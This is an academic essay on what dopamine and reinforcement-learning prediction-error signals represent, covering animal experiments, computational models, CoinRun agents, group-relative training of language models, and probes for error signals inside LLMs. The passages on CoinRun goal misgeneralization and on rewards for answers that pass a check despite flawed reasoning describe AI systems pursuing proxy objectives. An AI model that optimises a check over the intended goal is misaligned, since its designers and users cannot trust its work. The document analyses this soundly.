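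*Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment of this kind in rats. A rat put its nose into a port and smelled one of two odours, which indicated whether the left or the right well would deliver a drink. The drink was one or three drops of grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid. The rats responded faster when the drink was three drops, but the flavour made no difference to their speed, and they showed no significant preference between the flavours in a separate two-bottle test.

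Each session included four changes. In the first, the rat no longer got drops it had learned to expect, and in the second, it got extra drops. In the other two, the number of drops stayed the same but the flavour changed, once for all three drops and once for only the second drop.

The experimenters recorded from 30 probable dopamine neurons in the midbrain. As the standard theory predicts, the neurons fired less when drops were missing and more when drops were added. But they also fired more when the flavour changed, although δ should have been 0. The increase was about the same whether grape replaced punch or punch replaced grape, and neurons that responded strongly to one switch tended to respond strongly to the other. A single neuron's firing therefore indicated that something unexpected had happened, but not which unexpected event it was.

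Stalnaker and colleagues also analysed all 30 neurons together. They used most of the trials after each switch to find the typical firing pattern for each flavour, then checked which pattern the remaining trials matched better. This method, called decoding, identified the flavour better than chance as early as 175 milliseconds after the drink arrived. It worked only for drops whose flavour had changed, and only in roughly the first ten trials after the switch. The pattern seems to depend on the rat not having predicted the flavour, because if the neurons had been responding to the taste alone, decoding should have worked just as well at the end of a block.

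The responses of a group of neurons can reveal which of two flavours was delivered even when each neuron's response carries very little information about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each neuron's average responses to the two flavours differ by 0.3 standard deviations, and that half the neurons respond slightly more to grape and half slightly more to punch. The best guess from one neuron is right 56% of the time. If the neurons vary independently, the differences from 30 of them combine to 0.3 × √30 = 1.6 standard deviations, and the best guess is right 79% of the time. Making that guess requires knowing which neurons respond more to which flavour, because the total firing is the same for both.

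The same paper reports a similar result from scans of people smelling sweet and savoury food odours that they found equally pleasant. The researchers could tell from midbrain activity which odour had arrived, but only on the first trial after a switch. Because there were only two odours, the pattern could reflect either the one that came or the one that didn't. In their published replies to reviewers, Stalnaker and colleagues report a further analysis with four odours. It identified the unexpected odour that had arrived (p = 0.042) but not the expected one that was missing (p = 0.39). They consider these results tenuous and left them out of the paper.

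The replies also mention two findings that are harder to interpret. Stalnaker and colleagues could not decode the flavour when the number of drops changed, even though an unexpected extra drop of grape also delivers grape flavour unexpectedly. They suggest that the change in value may have drawn attention away from the flavour. In the group's original 2017 report of flavour responses, the neurons responded to a switch in flavour only when the rats' behaviour also changed. The group takes the change in behaviour as a sign that the rats had noticed the new flavour, but the finding would also fit a signal that marks whatever catches the animal's attention.

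### Learning about cues that have no value

Recordings alone can't show what the bursts do. In a blocking experiment, an animal does learn about the added cue if the reward keeps its value but changes flavour. In *Optogenetic blockade of dopamine transients prevents learning induced by changes in reward features*, Chang, Gardner and colleagues (2017) suppressed the dopamine bursts, and the rats did not learn from the change of flavour. So dopamine seems necessary for this learning, which an error in value can't explain.

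Other experiments remove reward from the first stage of learning. In sensory preconditioning, a rat first experiences one neutral cue followed by another, such as a tone followed by a light. The experimenter then pairs the light with food. If the rat later goes to the food cup when it hears the tone, it must have learned the link between tone and light at a time when neither predicted any reward.

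Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, combined this procedure with blocking. Their rats learned that cue A led to cue X. On other trials, a new cue, C, accompanied A, and X followed. Rats normally learn little about C in this situation because A already predicts X. On these trials, the experimenters used light to make dopamine neurons fire just as X began. They later paired X with sugar pellets and tested C alone. The rats went to the food cup, which means the extra firing had let them learn that C led to X. Stimulating the neurons two to three minutes after X, on trials with a different added cue, had no such effect.

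In a second experiment, the experimenters trained the rats on two links, from A to X and from B to Y, and suppressed dopamine neurons at the transition from B to Y. After X and Y had each been paired with food, the rats responded less to B than control rats did.

Making the food unattractive by pairing it with illness also changed the rats' response to C. They had apparently learned to expect that particular food, and not just something good. This counts against the explanation that the artificial burst attached value directly to C, which someone who thinks dopamine carries only δ could give.

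A more promising reply is that the animal can infer values. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors in a common framework*, found that dopamine neurons respond to cues that rats have never experienced with reward but have learned to link to a rewarded cue. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a review, treats this as a reward prediction that the neurons can access without any direct pairing. On this view, V draws on detailed knowledge of which events lead to which, while δ remains a single number. This can explain responses at the final test, but not why dopamine should matter in the first stage, when there was no reward to infer.

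### A separate error for each feature

Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman (2018), in *Rethinking dopamine as generalized prediction error*, propose that dopamine carries errors about sensory features as well as reward. Their model applies the successor representation to features, such as the taste of grape, instead of whole states. Let fⱼ be 1 if feature j is present in the new state and 0 if it isn't, and let Mⱼ(s) be the predicted discounted number of future encounters with it from state s. The error for that feature is

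δⱼ = fⱼ + γMⱼ(s′) − Mⱼ(s)

If reward itself is one of the features, its error is the ordinary δ, so the older theory becomes one part of the new one. For a single drop with nothing to follow, the errors are:

| What happens | Reward | Grape | Punch |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unexpected drop of grape | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| An expected drop of grape fails to come | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Punch comes in place of grape | 0 | −1 | +1 |
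| Grape comes in place of punch | 0 | +1 | −1 |

If a neuron carries the error for grape, its signal of size x is true when present and predicted encounters with grape together exceed the earlier prediction by x. The population's signal is true when this holds for every feature. In the third row, for example, the population would represent that there was one more punch than predicted, one less grape, and no change in reward. This content is about which outcome occurred. As with δ, one can still ask whether it concerns the animal's prediction or the world, and whether "grape" means the taste or the drink.

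However, the recordings don't show neurons that respond only to grape. Gardner and colleagues say that nobody knows which neurons carry which features, so in their simulations they add all the errors together and compare the sum with recorded firing. With equal weights, the errors for a flavour switch would add up to −1 + 1 = 0, and the neurons shouldn't respond. The model multiplies negative errors by a quarter, partly because a neuron's firing can fall less than it can rise. The sum is then 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, which fits the increase in firing that the experimenters observed for switches in both directions.

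A neuron that carried this sum would have an odd correctness condition. Its signal would be true if the unpredicted features, minus a quarter of the missing ones, came to x. It is hard to see how knowing that figure would help an animal do anything better. So on this version of the model, only the population has a content worth attributing to it.

The model also can't explain on its own why the rats lost interest in C when the food became unattractive. They had linked C to X before X was paired with food, so the model never updates C to predict food. Gardner and colleagues can reproduce the result if they assume that the animal later goes back over its experiences and updates its predictions as it does so.

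### Shares of one error

Another model, the vector model, addresses a different puzzle. Researchers recorded dopamine neurons in mice running through a virtual maze. Towers appeared on the left and right, and the mouse earned a reward for turning to the side with more towers. During the run, different neurons responded to different things, including the mouse's position, the direction it faced and the towers on one side. When the reward came, the neurons responded much more alike.

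The model explains this by dividing value among features. The estimate V is a sum of contributions, one for each feature φᵢ of the animal's situation, multiplied by a learned weight wᵢ. Each of the N neurons computes an error for one contribution and receives an equal share of the reward:

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ(s′) − φᵢ(s))

The errors of all the neurons add up to the ordinary δ. Suppose there are two neurons, one with a feature for position and the other with a feature for evidence. The position feature rises from 0 to 1 along the maze and has a weight of 0.4. The evidence feature goes from 0 to 1 when a tower settles which side is ahead and has a weight of 0.6. With γ = 0.9, a decisive tower halfway along produces errors of 0.4 × (0.45 − 0.5) = −0.02 and 0.6 × (0.9 − 0) = +0.54. The total is 0.52, the same as the usual equation gives.

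At the end of the maze, both features are 1 and V is 1. A fully expected reward of 1 arrives, and both features return to 0. The first neuron's error is 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 and the second's is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. As with the neurons that had different zero points, if each signal represented the mouse's prospects, both would be wrong, because nothing unexpected happened. The two errors sum to 0, which is correct for a fully expected reward.

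So one neuron's signal of size x must have a narrower condition, namely that its feature's contribution to the value estimate, plus its share of the reward, was x more than the old contribution. This condition can't be purely about the world. If the brain began to use a second feature that always accompanied the evidence, learning might split the weight of 0.6 between the two features, and the neuron's errors would then shrink even though nothing in the maze had changed. The population's total has the same candidate contents as δ, including a real improvement in the animal's prospects.

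The mouse recordings support the idea that these neurons carry parts of a *reward* error and don't just register what the mouse sees. A tower that adds to one side's lead makes a correct choice more likely, and neurons that responded to towers on one side responded more strongly when that side was already ahead than when it was behind.

In its simplest form, though, the model is hard to reconcile with the results from the flavour switches. Suppose one neuron's feature is the taste of punch. When the taste begins, the neuron's response depends on the feature's weight, which is the same whether or not the rat expected punch. Decoding should then have worked at the end of a block too, not only at the start. A defender could add a feature for "the flavour has just changed", since the model allows any feature, but that builds surprise into the description of the state.

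### Reward errors plus surprise

*What is dopamine doing in model-based reinforcement learning?* (Akam and Walton, 2021) examines two explanations for dopamine's role in this kind of learning. One is that dopamine signals an error that updates a successor representation, as in the generalised model. The other combines reward prediction errors with surprise signals, both of which Akam and Walton regard as already well established in dopamine activity.

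On the second explanation, a neuron's firing has two parts, each with its own correctness condition. The reward part has the same condition as δ, whichever that is. The surprise part is true if an event the animal considered unlikely has just happened, with a larger response for a less likely event. Neither condition specifies which event occurred. Combining signals from more neurons would make the signal more reliable, but the population would have the same content as one neuron.

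This explains why firing rose by about the same amount for both flavour switches. It also suggests how the burst could have helped rats learn about C. Other brain areas already represent C and X, so a surprise signal could prompt them to learn the link between recent events without specifying what those events were.

A single burst may have to carry both parts of the signal. A neuron that fires 0.5 above its resting level might be responding to a reward slightly better than expected or to a neutral surprise, and these require different changes in learning. The two parts may arrive at different times, as they seemed to in the monkeys that bid for juice, but this would help only if a receiving area responded differently to the early and late parts.

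Other evidence also counts against a neutral surprise signal. *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making*, a review, describes an experiment in which monkeys usually got either one drop of juice or three, with equal probability, and only rarely got two. Two drops is the average, so it should produce no error in value, but it is still surprising. The experimenters found a response to this kind of surprise in the lateral prefrontal cortex, but not in the striatum or the midbrain area where many dopamine neurons lie. This finding is a problem for the surprise account if that account is meant to cover every unlikely event. It may not apply to a change of flavour, since the monkeys got an unusual amount of a familiar drink.

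### What a decoder can read and what the brain can use

Of the three models, only the generalised error makes flavour part of what dopamine represents, and the best evidence for it is that flavour can be decoded from dopamine activity. But on a consumer-based theory, information in a signal counts towards its content only if using that information helps explain how the consumer succeeds. As one reviewer of the flavour study pointed out, an experimenter could easily decode the orientation of a line from cells in the retina, though those cells don't encode orientation. Stalnaker and colleagues reply that in their data flavour can be decoded only when the animal has mispredicted it, which is when the information would be useful for learning. That makes it more plausible that something uses the pattern, but an accidental by-product of surprise could have the same timing.

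In the vector model, the errors carry information that nothing uses. When an artificial neural network was trained on the maze, the errors of its units varied with a background pattern that repeated along the walls every 43 cm and had nothing to do with reward. Someone with access to all the units could learn about the pattern from their errors, but this information can average out when the errors are added together, and the network's learning doesn't depend on it.

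There are also physical reasons to doubt that the brain can read the flavour pattern. A single dopamine neuron's axon can branch through about a cubic millimetre of the striatum, and dopamine spreads beyond where it is released. If the receiving cells get a mixture from many neurons, they detect something close to the total, which was the same for grape and punch in the 30-neuron example. Stalnaker and colleagues reply that recent work challenges the idea that dopamine acts only by spreading in this way, and that how much of the flavour information is lost depends on where each neuron releases its dopamine.

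Another problem is that the ensemble's 30 neurons came from seven rats, with one to nine from each. The analysis lined up similar trials from different recordings, so no single brain contained the resulting pattern and no consumer received it. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a larger group of neurons in one rat might carry, but it can't show that anything in the rat responded to the pattern.

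The experiments with artificial bursts also give less support than they might seem to for the idea that dopamine signals identify the outcome. Light makes many dopamine neurons fire together and probably disrupts any fine pattern among them, yet the rats still learned specifically that C led to X. That specificity must have come from something other than the pattern. The same is true when the generalised model simulates the experiment, because it adds the same constant to the errors but lets it affect only features that were recently present. When Gardner and colleagues removed that restriction, the model wrongly predicted that rats would start going to the food cup in response to every cue in the first stage.

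A better test would control the pattern of firing across neurons separately from the total amount of firing. Suppose an experimenter recorded the firing that follows an unexpected grape drink in one rat, then reproduced it neuron by neuron while the same rat drank punch. If the rat came to expect grape, some consumer of the signal must be using the pattern. If scrambling the pattern while keeping the total the same did not change what the rat learned, only the experimenter would be using the pattern's information about flavour.

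Such a test would also help settle whether content belongs to a neuron or to a population. On a consumer-based theory, it belongs to whatever unit the consumer responds to. The letter *c* doesn't represent part of a cat, because readers respond to the whole word. In the same way, a population of neurons could represent grape flavour even if no single neuron in it does. If the consumer responds only to the population's total activity, the population can still have content, but that content won't include the flavour.

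Producer-based theories need different evidence. For Neander, it would matter whether the mechanism that produces the dopamine pattern has the function of responding to unexpected grape as such. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus* traces the response to two brain regions that could supply the missing prediction of flavour, and describes the changes in firing as specific rather than general. If that is right, the mechanism is sensitive to which outcome occurred, though this sensitivity could still be a side effect that selection never favoured.

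### The dispute since 2025

Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value*, review the experiments in rats and humans and conclude that dopamine carries a much richer signal than a single value error. They accept that dopamine responses fit the value theory well, but object that few researchers had tested its assumption that dopamine plays no part in learning about features without value. Both reviewers helped carry out the flavour study, and Schoenbaum is an author of most of the rat experiments described above, so replications by independent groups would be especially valuable.

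In a newer experiment, reported in *Devaluing memories of reward* (2025), a largely different group (Fry, Russell and colleagues) trained mice to expect sugar solution after a sound, then played the sound alone and made the mice ill. The mice later seemed to find the sugar less palatable, judging by how they licked it, although they had never been ill after drinking it. Apparently the sound had made them recall the taste of the sugar, and they had come to associate that taste with illness. Suppressing dopamine neurons while the sound was paired with illness made the later dislike much weaker, and stimulating them made it stronger.

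This is hard to explain with a single value error, since the mice learned about a particular taste that wasn't there. It is also somewhat hard to explain with the surprise account, because the sound was familiar by then. The result shows that dopamine helps the mouse learn about the taste of sugar but, as in Sharpe and colleagues' experiments, some other part of the brain might still be supplying the information about which outcome occurred.

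Other researchers try to keep the prediction error and widen what it covers. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* argues that a generalised error can explain why dopamine responds to sensory and motor features, but concedes that some findings seem to require more than that. In one recent set of recordings, dopamine release in part of the striatum grew with the intensity of a stimulus and shrank as the animal came to expect it, and a model that left out reward fitted the responses. In other parts of the striatum, Costa and colleagues also found errors about cues without value.

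These recordings measure release where the dopamine arrives, which is closer to what a consumer receives than midbrain firing is. They are evidence that some consumers get a signal about unpredicted sensory events. To show that the signal also represents *which* event occurred, researchers would have to find that two equally surprising and equally valuable events produce different release at the same target, and that the difference changes what the animal learns.

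## Assigning content to error signals in reinforcement-learning agents

A program's δ is easier to study than a monkey's, because anyone with the code can read the line that computes it, list the parts of the program that use it, and change any number to see what happens. But a program has no evolutionary history, so a theory that derives content from function needs another source for the function. That source could be the designer's intention, the code that computes the reward, the training process, or how the rest of the program uses the signal.

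A video game shows how these sources can conflict. In CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, a character starts at the far left of a level full of obstacles and a coin lies at the far right. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained with the coin always next to the wall at the right end. When the experimenters moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

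### Where a program's functions could come from

For most artefacts, we decide what a signal represents by looking to the designer's intentions. The designers of CoinRun wanted agents to collect coins, so on this view r = 1 represents a coin, and an agent that runs past the coin has failed. The term "goal misgeneralisation" depends on a similar appeal to what was intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also discusses an agent that goes for gems, and counts this as misgeneralisation if the agent is *meant* to collect lines instead, so the behaviour alone doesn't make it a mistake.

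On a theory based on intentions, the program's content derives from the designer's mind, which may be acceptable for a program, as it is for a road sign. A more serious problem is that the designer's intentions may not explain what the program does. Suppose a designer wants the agent to collect coins but mistakenly writes code that rewards touching the wall. The agent learns to run to the wall, and its estimates come to match the rewards it gets there. If r = 1 still represents a coin, the signal is false whenever there is no coin at the wall, but coins don't help explain why the agent learned what it did.

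The reward code avoids this problem, and it also determines the reward in cases that never came up in training. A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end would have given the same number on every completed training level. But the code contains only the rule about the coin, so it would have rewarded touching a coin anywhere. Fodor doubted that natural selection could settle questions of this kind, but an engineer can settle them here by reading the code, or by moving the coin and running it.

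Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, take a similar approach to value. They hold that a value estimate represents the total reward the agent can expect, because that is how value is formally defined. On their view, the reward signal isn't about anything in the agent's surroundings. An experimenter may reward a capuchin monkey with grapefruit, but the reward is neither the grapefruit nor its glucose, because sugar is more rewarding to a hungry monkey than to a full one and usually isn't rewarding to a cat at all. They conclude that the question of whether the signal is about grapefruit or glucose doesn't arise.

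This gives V a clear correctness condition. If V is 1 and the code will give no reward, V is wrong. Rusanen and colleagues also argue that such estimates serve to maximise reward, not to describe the world accurately. But an agent that chooses by comparing estimates needs them to be in roughly the right order, so its success does depend on their accuracy about future reward.

The argument about r is weaker, because reward could vary with the organism's state and still have a correctness condition. Keramati and Gutkin's definition makes reward depend on how much salt or sugar the body needs, and a brain can get that amount wrong. The formal view also has trouble accounting for programming errors. If someone typed a minus sign by mistake, so that each coin gave a reward of −1, the agent would learn to avoid coins and its estimates would converge on the correct totals. Every signal would then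 be as the formalism requires, so we can't explain why the minus sign is a mistake without mentioning what the designer wanted.

Training is the closest parallel to natural selection. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that training a neural network preserves combinations of weights (the adjustable strengths of its connections) that have the right effects and changes the others. A feature preserved because of an effect has the function of producing that effect. Persistence alone isn't enough to give something a function. For example, a leaking gas hose may stay unmended because its fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Butlin counts learning as a source of functions because, like natural selection, it can build up complex abilities that reliably produce an outcome.

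Butlin discusses agency and sets representation aside, but his account extends naturally to V. The critic's weights lasted because they made its estimates match the rewards that followed, so V's function is to match those rewards. Since this function depends on history, V keeps it after engineers stop training and freeze the weights.

In an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, training gives V its function, but δ gets its function from design. Training uses δ to choose among weights, but a programmer has already chosen how δ is computed. Butlin notes that forms of learning themselves originate in natural selection or in design.

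The fourth possible source is use. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, applies Shea's theory to an actor-critic program that balances a pole on a cart by moving the cart forwards or backwards. The trained program keeps the pole up whichever way it tips. A program that always moved the cart to the right would keep the pole up only if the hinge stopped it from tipping left. Tan argues that the trained program meets Shea's conditions for representing because feedback has stabilised its behaviour and its internal quantities guide that behaviour.

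As with animals, though, learning can't supply the standard for r, because r is the feedback that stabilised the behaviour. The pole balancer has no natural selection or survival to supply it instead, so on this argument the standard for r has to come from the designer or the code.

How an agent uses δ tells us more about what δ represents, because in a program we know exactly which part receives which signal. *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (Guan, Verch and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent in which each layer of the network makes its own value estimate, computes its own error and adjusts only its own weights. The agent acts on the average of the estimates. On 14 standard tasks, it often did about as well as agents that train all their layers from a single error.

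Suppose three layers estimate 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the episode then ends with a reward of 1. Their errors are +0.6, +0.4 and +0.2. The average estimate was too low by 0.4, but the program never computes an error to correct the average. On a consumer-based theory, there are therefore three signals, each about one layer's estimate, and none about the average, which is the estimate the agent acts on. Researchers would have to trace where each dopamine cell's output goes before drawing a similar conclusion about dopamine.

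### The coin and the wall

We can work out what δ would be when the coin moves by simplifying CoinRun to a corridor of eleven squares. The wall is one step beyond the last square, and during training the coin is there too. Collecting the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, V after training is 1 on the last square and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 on the middle square, five squares earlier. In the real game, a level ends when the agent collects the coin, dies or runs out of time, but in this version reaching the wall also ends the episode.

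Critics that rely on different features of the picture could produce exactly these estimates throughout training. One might use the distance to the coin, another the distance to the wall, and a third the average of the two.

Now the experimenter removes the coin, and the agent runs to the bare wall. For the critic that goes by the wall, V was 1 just before, so δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. On another level, the experimenter puts the coin halfway along the corridor. The same critic's estimate there is still 0.6, so when the agent collects the coin, δ = 1 + 0 − 0.6 = +0.4. The other critics give different results:

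| Test | r | Critic that goes by the coin | Critic that goes by the wall | Critic that averages the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare wall | 0 | V = 0, δ = 0 | V = 1, δ = −1 | V = 0.5, δ = −0.5 |
| Coin halfway | 1 | V = 1, δ = 0 | V = 0.6, δ = +0.4 | V = 0.8, δ = +0.2 |

The code fixes r, so in each test r is the same for all three critics and only V differs. Anyone who knows r can therefore work out V from δ and learn which features the critic uses.

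The second critic's estimate may still be about future coin reward rather than the wall. Neander's approach gives some reason to think it is about the wall, because training favoured a sensitivity to the wall and this critic may not respond to the coin at all. On that reading, V = 1 beside a bare wall is correct, which makes the learning rule's next step hard to explain. The agent has reached the wall, as the estimate implied, yet δ is −1 and, with α = 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.5, then to 0.25 after another visit. The rule corrects V by comparing it with r, and the code gives r for coins. If V is an estimate of future coin reward, the critic was wrong at the bare wall and the correction makes sense.

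A defender of the wall interpretation could point out that engineers usually fix an agent's weights before testing it. The estimate then stays at 1 however often the agent finds a bare wall, so only the agent's past connects the estimate with coins, and in the past the coin was always at the wall. But the reward in training depended on the coin. The code would have given a reward of 1 for the coin even without the wall, whereas without the coin it would have given no reward and training would not have preserved the same weights. On Butlin's view, V therefore has the function of matching the reward for coins, although it does so by responding to the wall, much as a monkey's reward signal may have the function of tracking nourishment but respond to sweetness.

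The errors also show how much it matters whether the signal's content is about the world or about the system's estimates. At the bare wall, the payoff is 1 below the estimate, but the agent's actual prospects haven't changed. They were already 0 because that level had no coin, so the whole −1 comes from the critic's overestimate. Similarly, if the agent was about to collect the halfway coin anyway, its actual expectation was 1, not 0.6, and the whole +0.4 comes from an underestimate. If we instead define the true expectation by averaging over the training levels, the −1 at the wall is a real drop, because a coin almost always followed on those levels.

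The most direct way to test whether V depends on the coin or the wall is to show the critic pictures with a coin but no wall, or a wall but no coin, and record V. A different kind of test is to move the coin and let learning continue. If V comes to follow the coin, that favours "coin reward" on a theory like Buckner's, which assigns content according to where learning is heading.

Behavior is less direct evidence, because an agent can run into a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then placed the coin at random. The agent got the coin on 59.13% of levels, but this is weak evidence that it was looking for coins, because a baseline agent got it on 55.50% and the small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. The experimenters also saw the trained agent run past the coin without seeking it out. That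 behavior is mainly evidence about the actor. In many actor-critic agents, V is used only to compute δ, so the critic could give the coin a high value even if the actor has only learned to go right.

Changing the training levels can separate the coin from the wall. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins anywhere. Even during training, these agents could estimate value more accurately from the coin than from the wall. But results from these agents can't show what V represented in an agent that had always found the coin at the wall.

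### Rewards that differ from the objective

The reward code and the designer's objective can differ even if nobody has made a mistake. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes between the reward an agent learns from and a measure of fitness, which scores how well the agent does over its whole life. For a given learner, the best reward is the one that leads to the highest fitness, and it need not be the fitness measure itself.

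In one simulation, an agent lives in a small grid with food in one place and water in another. Its fitness depends only on how often it is not hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. The best reward found also favoured not being thirsty, although thirst was not part of the fitness measure.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the learner has γ = 0, so its estimates cover only the next reward. If only eating earns reward, a drink produces δ = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. The agent doesn't learn to go to the water, so it seldom gets to eat. If the designer adds a reward of 0.2 for a drink, δ is +0.2 and the agent learns to drink. A learner that looked far enough ahead wouldn't need the extra reward, because V after the drink would include the value of the later meal.

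This is a problem for the view that r represents how much of the designer's objective the agent has achieved. The drink gave the agent no food, so on that view the 0.2 is false, even though it has the effect the designer intended. A theory based on the designer's intention must therefore distinguish what the designer wants the agent to achieve from what the designer wants the signal to do. If the content comes from the code, r = 0.2 represents that the agent has had a drink, but if it comes from the signal's effect on learning, r might be closer to an instruction to repeat what led to it.

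The same could be true of animals. The two-lever case above supported reading r as a measure of benefit, because the animal lost out when r was too high for water. But if an animal gives too little weight to the future, selection might favour an r for some food that is higher than the food's immediate benefit. The high r would then not be a malfunction, so a mismatch between r and benefit doesn't by itself show that the signal is wrong.

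### Comparing answers with each other

Some training methods for language models use reward without predicting it. Suppose a model writes four answers to the same mathematics question, and a checking program gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Here both are 0.5, so the results, called advantages, are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

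An advantage resembles δ, but it compares an answer with its siblings and not with a prediction. The same right answer gets a different advantage if the other three turn out differently:

| Rewards for the four answers | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | – |

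Shea's argument for meta-representation doesn't apply here, because it requires the system to use the signal to correct a stored estimate. The program computes the group's average, which could be called an estimate of how well the model does on this question, only after the answers are scored. It includes the answer being evaluated in the average, and discards the average after the update. The program uses the signal only to change how the model answers. In this respect the signal is like the output of the thermometer device that opened a vent, which was about the temperatures, not the readings.

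If the advantage is about the world, it could mean that the answer did better than the others in its group, or that it did better than the model usually does on this question. These can differ because four answers are a small sample. If the model gets the question right half the time, all four answers will be right in about one group out of sixteen, and each will have an advantage of 0. That is correct as a comparison within the group, but each answer was better than the model's average of 0.5. The second meaning better explains why training works, since making an answer more likely improves the model only if the answer is better than what the model would otherwise write.

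What the advantage represents about an answer depends in turn on what r represents. Suppose the checking program looks only at the final number, and the fourth answer reached the right number through two mistakes that cancelled out. Its reward of 1 is true if r = 1 means "passes the check", but false if r = 1 means "is correct" in the sense that the reasoning is sound. On the second reading, the reward should have been 0 and the advantages should have been +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. One false reward therefore makes all four advantages wrong, even those of the answers that the program scored correctly.

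The code supports the content "passes the check", and the designer's intention supports "is correct". If the two differ for some answers during training, training also supports "passes the check", because it preserves whatever habits produced passing answers, including lucky ones. If they never differed, the training history would be like that of the coin and the wall, and the code would again support "passes the check". One could also treat a pass as evidence of correctness, as de Font-Reaulx treats reward as evidence of basic value. Then r = 1 would be misleading in this case, as the taste of a sweetener might be.

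These signals usually exist only in the training program. Engineers keep the model's weights after training, but running the model doesn't involve computing rewards or advantages. An actor-critic agent can likewise run without its critic. A finished model may therefore have no prediction error to interpret, unless it computes something similar as it processes and generates text.

### Looking for prediction errors inside language models

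In principle, a language model could contain an error signal that meets Shea's condition. Most language models are transformers, networks that process a text through a series of layers. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a proof by Wang and colleagues that, with suitable weights, each layer of a simplified transformer carries out one round of temporal-difference learning on the states and rewards in its input. The network's weights stay fixed, while each layer uses errors of the usual form to correct an estimate of value, w. An error signal in such a network would meet Shea's condition because its only use is to correct this estimate. But the proof concerns weights chosen for this purpose, and a model that learned from ordinary text might have nothing like them.

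In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for such signals in Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict text. In their first task, the model played a game through its prompt. It chose left or right, reached one of two states, and chose again to get a reward. The first choice never produced a reward directly, so playing well required valuing it for what it led to. The model often found the best strategy. A simulated learner that used prediction errors and included later rewards matched the model's choices better than one that used only immediate rewards.

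The activity in each of the model's 80 layers is a list of 8,192 numbers, each of which can help represent many different things. The experimenters therefore trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express such a list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once, and compared these features with the simulated learner's errors. The most closely matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the errors. When they set this feature to 0, the model did worse at the game and its choices were less like the simulated learner's. Removing the feature least correlated with the errors didn't have the same effect on its choices. Holding the error-like feature at −10 made features in later layers correlate less with the learner's values and errors.

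These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation alone, because they show that later layers use the feature. They don't show that the model uses it *as an error*. A correlation of 0.58 means the feature accounts for about a third of the variance in the simulated errors, so it may carry other information that the model needs. A more specific test would be to increase the feature's activation just after one choice, then check whether the model's preference for that choice rose by a corresponding amount while its other preferences stayed the same.

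In a second task, the model read a record of a separate learning program's moves and rewards in a 5 × 5 grid and predicted the program's next move. Demircan and colleagues found features with correlations of at least 0.75 with the program's errors, and removing four of them made the predictions much worse. But it is unclear whose error these features would be about. They might represent that a route is better than the model had estimated, or that the program had just done better than the program expected. The second would be a meta-representation in a direct sense, since it would be about another system's estimate. The correlation supports both readings because the model and the program had access to the same moves and rewards.

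A third task involved no reward. The model read a long sequence of names, produced by a random walk through a network of linked points, and predicted the next name. One feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the errors of a learner that predicts future visits to each point, while the best correlation for simple surprise at the next name was 0.18. Removing the error-like feature reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, although similar features soon reappeared in later layers. Whether dopamine signals a generalised error or simple surprise is still disputed, but in this task the evidence favours the generalised error.

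Demircan and colleagues note that their autoencoders were specific to each task, that other models might not give the same results, and that they don't know how the model computes these features. If the features are real error signals, their origin is unusual, because they arose from training to predict text. No programmer wrote them, and the model hadn't learned by trial and error to win such games. On an account like Butlin's, any function these features have comes from that training, so their function could be to help predict a sequence, even when the sequence describes rewards.

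Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals in models solving mathematics problems. At the end of each paragraph of an answer, they had the model finish the answer several times and used the share of correct results to estimate its chance of success. They treated the change in this estimate from one paragraph to the next as the prediction error. They then trained small networks, called probes, to predict either the chance of success or the change in it from the model's internal activity. They called the numbers in that activity that mattered most to the first kind of probe "value neurons", and those that mattered most to the second "dopamine neurons".

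This error differs from the one in the Llama study, where the simulated learner's errors depended on its own estimates, which could be wrong. Xu and colleagues measured how the model's actual chance of success changed, which is a fact about the model and the problem. If an internal signal closely tracked this change, that would support reading the signal as a change in real prospects. But the correlation was weak, averaging 0.281 across layers when they counted only large changes and 0.152 when they included smaller ones.

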